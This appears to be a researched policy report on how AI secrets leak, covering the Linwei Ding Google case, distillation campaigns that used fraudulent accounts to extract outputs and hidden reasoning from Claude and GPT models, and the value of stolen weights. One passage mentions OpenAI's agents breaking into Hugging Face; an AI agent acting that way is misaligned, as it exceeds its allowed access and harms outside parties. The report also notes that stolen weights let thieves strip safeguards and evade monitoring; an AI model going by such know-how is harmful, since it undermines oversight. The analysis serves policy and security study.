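Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential material to a personal account. That month he also had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer. The Wire China reports that he eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages, including 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets.

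According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not mention model weights. Much of the material concerned hardware, so it only partly fits RAND's definition of an algorithmic secret. It was more about how to build and run the machine that trains a model than how to design the model.

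Google's monitoring did not catch Ding in time. Its software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and the way he copied the documents removed information that would have helped flag them. In early December 2023 the company noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge at the office in California. Google discovered the rest only after an outsider reported later that month that Ding had presented his own start-up, Zhisuan, at an event in Beijing.

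Ding tried to profit from his connection with Google by telling investors that he could replicate and improve its computing platform. Three large investment firms turned down the project that he and Rongshu's chairman were promoting, and one complained that the technical explanation lacked detail. Ding then won a place at the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which signed an agreement to take 7% of his company, a stake for which it normally paid $300,000. Prosecutors said his application included a video in which he explained technology that Google had built.

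Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, though the Justice Department said he downloaded the secrets to his own computer in December 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer as telling the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents.

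The defence chose that witness, but an earlier episode supports the same conclusion. Before the uploads began, a recruiter passed on feedback from a Chinese company that was considering hiring Ding. Its technical staff worried that Google employees might struggle elsewhere because Google built so much of its own infrastructure. Some of what Ding knew may have had what RAND calls low transferability.

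In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the trade-secret convictions stood. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

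On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. NDTV Profit reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as calling the crime a "systematic, brazen effort". American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not attribute a large loss to Ding.

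In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The trial established that Ding committed a large theft and gained some personal benefit, but it did not establish that a Chinese company gained technically. That is weak evidence that the documents were useless, because the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and he never had the chance to build his platform there with the files.

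### The OpenAI forum and the lawsuits

There is less public evidence about other cases. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The newspaper did not name any competitor that benefited.

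An internal forum is a good place to look for short, valuable secrets, because researchers use it to explain ideas to one another in plain language. Outsiders learned of the break-in more than a year after it happened. They don't know which discussions the hacker read, so they cannot tell whether those discussions contained anything a rival could use.

Disputes between companies usually begin when an employee leaves. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk write that the former employer commonly accuses the employee of copying secrets in the last days of the job, hiding the copying and going straight to a competitor. The lawyers, who advise companies on protecting trade secrets, write that such secrets can be worth years of work and billions of dollars to a rival, but they cite no case in which anyone measured such a gain.

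In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok chatbot before a planned move to OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged any theft or that the former employees used the secrets in their new jobs.

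It is much easier to show that an employee copied a file than that a competitor benefited from it, because computers often log copying but the victim cannot see what happens inside the other company. Someone who remembers a method and explains it to new colleagues may leave no record, so court cases probably miss many of the leaks that worried RAND's experts most.

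## How much does training on a rival's outputs transfer?

Developers can distil a rival's model, meaning train their own model on its outputs, without a break-in or a disloyal employee. Distillation can transfer particular skills, such as solving maths problems or writing software, but not the model itself. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They have published figures for the size of some of these campaigns, but not for how many months they saved the developers.

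### Collecting, filtering and training

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With today's language models, distillation usually means having a stronger model, called the teacher, write training data for another model, called the student.

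The developer first sends the teacher many questions in the field where it wants the student to improve, and saves the replies, preferably with the working as well as the result. It then discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly laid out. For maths and code, a program can do much of this filtering by checking the result or running the code. Finally, the developer trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the same text.

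Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small version of this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, then translated and processed them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

A developer that distils its own model has more to work with. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from a list of probabilities, and the owner of the teacher can see the whole list. The student can then train on a mixture of ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities:

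L = (1 − α) L_text + α L_teacher

L is the error that training is meant to reduce. L_text measures how badly the student predicts real text, L_teacher measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets how much each counts. A rival with ordinary customer access usually sees only the words the teacher chose, not its probabilities, so it gets less information from each answer.

In reinforcement learning, the teacher can also score the student's attempts in place of human raters, so the student learns from its judgement of quality without copying its sentences. The teacher can write the practice tasks too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses and adds that a distiller may want tens of thousands of unique tasks.

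### What the student does not get

Distillation transfers behaviour such as the teacher model's way of breaking a problem into steps, its patterns of software tool use and its criteria for a good answer. The student model does not receive the teacher's weights or the engineering system that trained them. Toner told the Senate that a developer cannot steal a whole model this way, but can speed up or skip certain phases of building its own.

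The student also has to get most of its general knowledge elsewhere. The largest campaign that Anthropic has described involved 28.8 million exchanges, which would yield about 29 billion words if we assume 1,000 words per answer. According to Toner, developers train frontier models on several trillion words. The distilled answers would be about 1% of three trillion words.

That 1% could still matter a lot. Much of the text on the internet does little to teach a model how to repair a large program, but a distiller can request thousands of examples of such repairs. The student model must already be good enough to learn from them. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, though it can preserve selected skills in smaller models that are cheaper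 to run.

Some companies hide part of their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers because it is such useful training material. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that outsiders extracted some of this hidden reasoning, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

### When distillation needs permission

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics routinely use commercial models in their research. Toner says the industry largely accepts this academic use as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

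OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop rival models, and Anthropic has similar restrictions. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that uses Claude is usually breaking Anthropic's rules even if it does not train on the outputs.

Distilling a model against a company's terms is a breach of contract, but distillation is not illegal in itself. American export controls do not easily cover it. Kevin Wolf, who used to oversee those controls, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model over the internet is not exporting it. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. American officials have threatened sanctions, and Congress has considered legislation.

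Not all the companies accused of training on a rival's outputs are Chinese. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers also face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data.

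### Anthropic's accusations

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid service, according to Just Security. The first detailed figures came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

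On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. According to a report on Euronext's website, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In the letter, as quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on the company.

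| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and carrying out long tasks |

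The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy human customer might send as many, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests targeting one skill.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a surprisingly small share, less than 1%, of those Anthropic reported in February. Claude's grading could be more useful per exchange than an ordinary answer, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more heavily. Even so, 150,000 exchanges can hardly account for a whole frontier model.

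Anthropic had "high confidence" in the February attributions. It relied on network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The case against MiniMax is the most detailed, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model mid-campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Everyday users might also switch to the newest version, but probably not on that scale so quickly.

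Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to rely on its account. It competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns to argue for stricter limits on chip exports. Even with perfect logs, outsiders could see only what the Chinese companies asked for. They could not tell which answers the companies trained on or what difference those answers made.

### The September advisory

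On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They said distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

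The agencies allege that Moonshot took data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

Some entries need more explanation than the agencies give. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out at the start of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without a fraudulent account. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check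 software for its own staff, which may break Anthropic's rules but is not distillation.

They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The answers themselves probably cost little. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2% of $5.6 million. If distillation saved DeepSeek a large sum, the savings came from avoiding the research and human labour needed to produce answers of that quality.

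The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns, and that the agencies call even awareness only likely.

### The replies, and what is public

Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions. Alibaba had also not immediately replied to the June accusation. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

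The Chinese government responded on the companies' behalf. An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world. The ministry also accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry defended distillation more than it addressed the charge, which concerns fraudulent accounts and violated terms of service.

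Some Chinese developers have written about training on the outputs of American models, which provides independent evidence of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. One of the papers, from April 2025, shows that Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. The practice is well documented, but the evidence for the scale of the hidden campaigns, the use of fraudulent accounts and the link to particular released models still comes from statements by American companies and agencies.

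On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, the company named in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, then cited anonymous sources in reporting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek model had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK found no public technical records that confirm this.

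### Experiments with and without a stronger teacher

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of distillation, because researchers can train the same student model with and without the teacher model's outputs. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on maths questions. The training data for one version contained only questions and final answers, while the data for the others included reasoning written by a commercial model.

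| What the student trained on | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, reasoning from a stronger model raised the score about fifteenfold compared with bare answers. On the competition problems, it added only one to five points. A plausible explanation is that the small model already had most of what it needed for school arithmetic but lacked the ability for much harder work. Its initial score of under 1% also suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to present one. The result shows that worked reasoning is valuable, but not that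 a frontier model has to write it.

The type of teacher can matter more than its size. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with fewer than a billion weights to summarise and classify text. It compared two teachers with eight billion weights each, only one of which reasoned before answering. The reasoning teacher's student wrote summaries that scored 18.7 points higher than the untrained model's. The other teacher's student gained 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But a different teaching system produced the best small classifier, so a developer that wants several skills may need several teachers.

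Training on a stronger model's outputs can sometimes lower a model's scores. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), researchers used a model with 14 billion weights to teach chemistry to one with eight billion. The smaller model's score rose by 6.5 points on one set of questions but fell by 3.9 and 5.0 points on two others. Data from a specialist version of the smaller model gave better results overall. The researchers conclude that the teacher's answers have to suit the student.

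In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model with 0.6 billion weights got a more useful training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from a much larger model. For a student with 1.7 billion weights, the larger outside teacher gave the more useful signal on one of the tests. The researchers interpret this to mean that a very small model cannot use reasoning too different from its own. If so, a well-equipped laboratory with a strong model of its own would gain more from distilling frontier models than a weaker laboratory would.

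The benefit of a stronger teacher also depends on how much stronger it is. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared a teacher with 14 billion weights to one with 72 billion. The larger teacher was generally the better choice when it scored much higher than the smaller one. On some tasks, though, at least one student did worse after distillation than before, and neither teacher reliably helped with certain logic puzzles.

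Even weak teachers can help. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained a student model with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, pairing it with each of 24 teachers in turn. The gain generally grew with the teacher's size and training, but teachers smaller than the student, or trained on less text, also improved it with a well-chosen α. These students learned from the teachers' full probabilities, which a rival usually cannot buy.

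All of these student models are tiny compared with frontier models, and most of the tests cover narrow skills. The results make it plausible that a competent rival can quickly improve its model's coding or reasoning by training on the right answers. They don't establish how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without Claude's outputs. Measuring that would require two full training runs of the same large model, one with those outputs and one without, and only Moonshot could do that for Kimi K3.

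### How much of the catching up it explains

American agencies and congressional witnesses disagree on how much distillation matters. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it significantly shortens development and call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner told senators in April that it clearly helps, but that several other factors are "at least as important". She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely, and said that public information does not show how large its effect is. She warned against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft, because Chinese engineers are innovative. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs.

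Toner spoke five months before the agencies published their list of models. The list strengthens the case that distillation is widespread, but the agencies infer its importance mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Because requests are cheap, a company might send millions of them even for a modest improvement. So Toner's assessment still seems better supported than the agencies'.

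The dates in the Kimi K3 case also suggest that training on a rival's outputs played a limited role. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July. If the accusation is true, Moonshot had less than two months to collect the data, filter it and train on it. That is enough time to improve a model late in training, but Moonshot must have built most of the underlying model already.

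A follower that distils a released model also has to wait for the release. But it can use the teacher's answers as a starting point and then improve through its own reinforcement learning, and the gains from weak teachers show that a student doesn't have to be worse than its teacher to benefit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore goes too far in concluding that China can "never get ahead" of the United States because it distils American models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues nearly the opposite, warning that each distilled generation locks in gains for Chinese developers just as AI may begin to speed up AI research.

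Nobody in this dispute has estimated how many months distillation saves. The closest available figure is a British government assessment that the leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the American frontier, "likely assisted by distillation", as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports. That lag already reflects any help from distillation, as does every lag that evaluators measured in 2026, so a thief who already distils a model would gain less from stealing its weights than one who does not.

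Blocking access to a single model will not show how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation as long as another American developer's models are easier to distil. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its tighter defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If Chinese laboratories depended on Claude, their next models should have fallen further behind, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best publicly available closed models when Moonshot published it in November, by Raschka's count. Moonshot may not have needed much American data, or it may have collected the data from another developer. According to The Information's sources, Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser.

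## How much does a rival gain from stolen weights?

A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model at once, and the model may be months ahead of anything the rival has built. Most of that advantage disappears as the stolen model ages. If a rival is seven months behind and steals a two-month-old model, its lasting gain would be roughly one to two months, based on 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. The gain could approach five months if the rival managed to continue the model's development from the point its owner had reached.

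### What a thief can do with the weights

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model. A developer that sells access can turn customers away, record what they ask and close their accounts, but it can't do any of this when someone runs a copy on their own chips. This matters most to people the developer won't serve. A Chinese laboratory with Claude's weights, for example, would no longer need fraudulent accounts to use the model.

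The thief can also strip out the model's safeguards, because further training can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned people who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it detected them partly because it runs the model itself. Nobody would be monitoring a stolen copy. Some people have harmless reasons for wanting a model with fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead.

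Further training can also add skills. A state could adapt the model to its own languages, or to military data it would never send to an American company. The weights make distillation easier too. Unlike a paying customer, a thief can see the model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, and collect as many answers as his chips can produce.

Stolen weights reveal a model's architecture, or internal design, but not much else about how the developer built it, according to Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he says he wrote in little over an hour. A reader replied that even the architecture is hard to work out from a bare list of numbers, though some file formats spell it out.

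Banerjee makes an important exception for models trained on a developer's internal documents, because a thief may be able to get trade secrets out of such a model by asking it questions. The same reader doubted that frontier models have such documents in their training data. But *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that Google engineers have used an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary data. Someone who stole a model like that might also get some of the company's methods.

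Selling access to a stolen model is unlikely to be profitable. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices, and that the model's owner could respond by releasing its best model. He thinks another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but he isn't sure they would be worth that much.

### Chips, missing methods and age

Running one copy of a frontier model takes few chips. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, 25 chips can hold them, though running the model takes some extra memory. A criminal group could rent that many. But a rival would have to run thousands of copies at once to replace a large part of a research staff, and it also needs those chips for experiments and for training its own models.

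This is a serious limit for Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Chinese companies rent many chips abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore, but running a stolen model in someone else's data centre would increase the risk of discovery.

The thief also lacks the training data, the code and the record of failed experiments. He can adjust the finished model, but he has to use his own methods to train a successor from scratch. He also doesn't get any improvements the owner makes after the theft.

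### Released and unreleased models

The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief could have had without them. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights add little to what anyone can download. Raschka puts the best open-weight model about three months behind as of early December 2026. With that gap, someone who steals a model a month after its release can expect a free equivalent about two months later.

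A rival can also use a released model for research through an ordinary or fraudulent account. Stealing the weights would then do little to speed up its work, unless the developer had blocked the uses the rival cared about.

A rival can use an unreleased model only by stealing it. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a model, GPT-8, that it uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research too. He thinks an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth stealing. Delaney and Acharya argue that a follower can reach the frontier only by stealing models while they are still internal, since developers test and refine them for months before release. They expect companies to keep the models most useful for research to themselves for longer, to avoid helping competitors.

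Anthropic, for example, began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. A thief who copied the model when internal use began would have had it six weeks before the announcement, and even then Anthropic did not release it to the public.

### How long the gain lasts

Suppose a rival's own models are *L* months behind the frontier and it steals a model that is *a* months old. On the day of the theft, its lag in usable capability falls from *L* to *a*. The lag then grows by a month every month as the frontier advances. If the rival's own models improve at the same pace as the frontier, they match the stolen model after *L* − *a* months, and by then the lag is back to *L*. The rival has had a better model for those months but has gained nothing lasting.

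Now suppose the stolen model makes the rival's progress *m* times faster. The rival matches the stolen model after only (*L* − *a*)/*m* months, when its lag is *a* + (*L* − *a*)/*m*. The lasting gain is the difference between that and the original lag:

*L* − [*a* + (*L* − *a*)/*m*] = (*L* − *a*)(1 − 1/*m*)

A rival seven months behind (*L* = 7) that steals a two-month-old model (*a* = 2) gains 0.8 months if the speed-up *m* is 1.2, and 2.5 months if *m* is 2. With the fivefold speed-up that Banerjee imagines for GPT-8, it would gain four months. The gain cannot exceed *L* − *a*, or five months here, so on these assumptions the rival cannot overtake the developer just by stealing its model. An American company two months behind the leader would gain nothing from a two-month-old model.

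The formula probably overstates the gain from research help. It assumes that the rival has enough chips to use the model widely from the first day, that the frontier advances at a steady pace, and that the owner doesn't respond to the theft. The multiplier *m* must compare the rival's progress with and without the stolen model, so it is smaller for a rival that already uses good models in its research. The extra help also shrinks as the rival's own models catch up with the stolen one.

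The most important assumption is that the rival uses the stolen model as a research tool but does not build directly on it. This has the opposite effect, because it can make the formula underestimate the rival's gain. If the rival could improve the stolen model at the frontier's pace, it would stay *a* months behind and keep the whole five months, even with *m* = 1. It could probably do part of this, since developers often improve a finished model with more training. But the next generation usually requires a new training run with new methods, which the weights do not supply. Five months is therefore the most the rival could gain in this example.

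The starting lag also depends on how much the rival already distils. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the measured lag is about six and a half. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. If so, a rival that could not distil would gain 11 months by stealing a two-month-old model, while one that already distils would gain only four and a half. The estimate is rough, and good engineering may account for some of the difference between the expected and measured lags.

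### How much current models speed up research

The formula needs the speed-up in overall progress, which is smaller than the speed-up in researchers' work, because research also depends on experiments that take up chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a way to convert one into the other. If AI makes the staff's work *s* times faster and the compute for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve about *s*^0.55 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so

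*m* = ⅔ × *s*^0.55 + ⅓

The table applies this to four figures from 2026 for the speed-up at leading companies. The rival is again seven months behind and steals a two-month-old model.

| Source of the figure | Speed-up of researchers' work (*s*) | Speed-up of overall progress (*m*) | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.18 | 0.8 months |
| Private estimate cited by the AI Futures Project | 1.7 | 1.23 | 0.9 months |
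| Thomas Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.44 | 1.5 months |
| Anthropic's staff survey, taken literally | 4 | 1.76 | 2.2 months |

The estimate of 2.5 comes from Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do (Kwa, 2026). He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then under a standard economic model their total output is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level.

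Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on important code. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. If the programs are 1.83 times as long, a figure he calls sketchy, his estimate falls to around 2. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The survey figure is the least reliable. Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Redwood Research complains that the company hardly explained what it asked them. Redwood suspects that employees who had thought carefully about the question would say closer to 1.5 times. Anthropic also wrote that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. The survey figure could still be right, because even a fourfold speed-up of staff would leave *m* below 2,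 though not far below.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. Kwa recalls a 2025 experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an internal staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and framing. Faster work also isn't always more valuable. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped.

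Measurements of finished work have similar problems. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long 41 engineers' contributions to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when an engineer contributed, the work would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

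Even if researchers' speed were measured perfectly, its effect on overall progress would still be uncertain. Redwood Research considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for this conversion somewhat plausible, as well as 0.55. For Kwa's central estimate, an exponent of 0.55 gives a gain of 1.5 months, while 0.3 gives 0.9 months and 0.7 gives 1.9. In notes on a paper about AI that speeds up AI research, METR (2026) called the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the analysis. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

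The gains in the table are probably too high for a rival that already has decent models, because the table compares the stolen model with no AI at all. If the rival's own models speed up its progress by a factor of 1.18 and the stolen one would raise this to 1.44, the relevant *m* is 1.44/1.18, or 1.22. The gain is then 0.9 months instead of 1.5.

These figures may soon be out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that AI made coding twice as fast at the leading companies, and that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months. If that continued, coding would be three times as fast as without AI after five months and five times as fast after ten. Coding is only part of research, but the value of stealing an unreleased model would rise as the speed-up grew.

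### The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which the American company OpenBrain races its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would then tighten its security. Intelligence leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one.

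In the scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. By August China is two months behind. Its AI systems make its research ten times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. The scenario attributes China's slower pace mainly to a shortage of chips, since China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain alone has 20%. But OpenBrain has also moved on to Agent-3 by then, so the age of the stolen model must explain some of the difference.

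The formula predicts a smaller gain from the theft than the scenario describes. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so tripling their rate of improvement doubles the overall rate of progress. With *L* = 6, *a* = 1 and *m* = 2, China gains 2.5 months and ends up 3.5 months behind. China does better in the scenario because DeepCent trains Agent-2 further instead of using it only as a research tool, and because a remaining spy passes on the design of Agent-3. Building directly on Agent-2 would have cut the lag to one month in February, and the chip shortage could explain why it had grown to two by August.

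Measuring a rival's lag in months also becomes misleading when research accelerates. At OpenBrain's 2026 pace of 1.5 times normal, a six-month lag equals nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If OpenBrain averaged ten times the normal pace in the summer of 2027, a two-month lag would equal 20 months of ordinary progress. China would then be further behind in algorithms, even though its lag had shrunk from six months to two.

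In its 2026 review of the scenario, the AI Futures Project judged the six-month lag basically right, citing an analysis that put it at about seven months. But it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects the way it does in the scenario. If China's chips remain spread among competing companies, a thief would find it harder to run a stolen model at the scale described in the scenario.

Some readers found it naive to suppose that China would steal only one model. In the story, OpenBrain responds to the theft by closing many of its fast outside connections, so that copying the much larger Agent-3 would take more than three months. One of the scenario's authors told the critics that the decision to include only one theft had been a toss-up. He argued that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder, and that China, only two or three months behind, had too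 little to gain from one.

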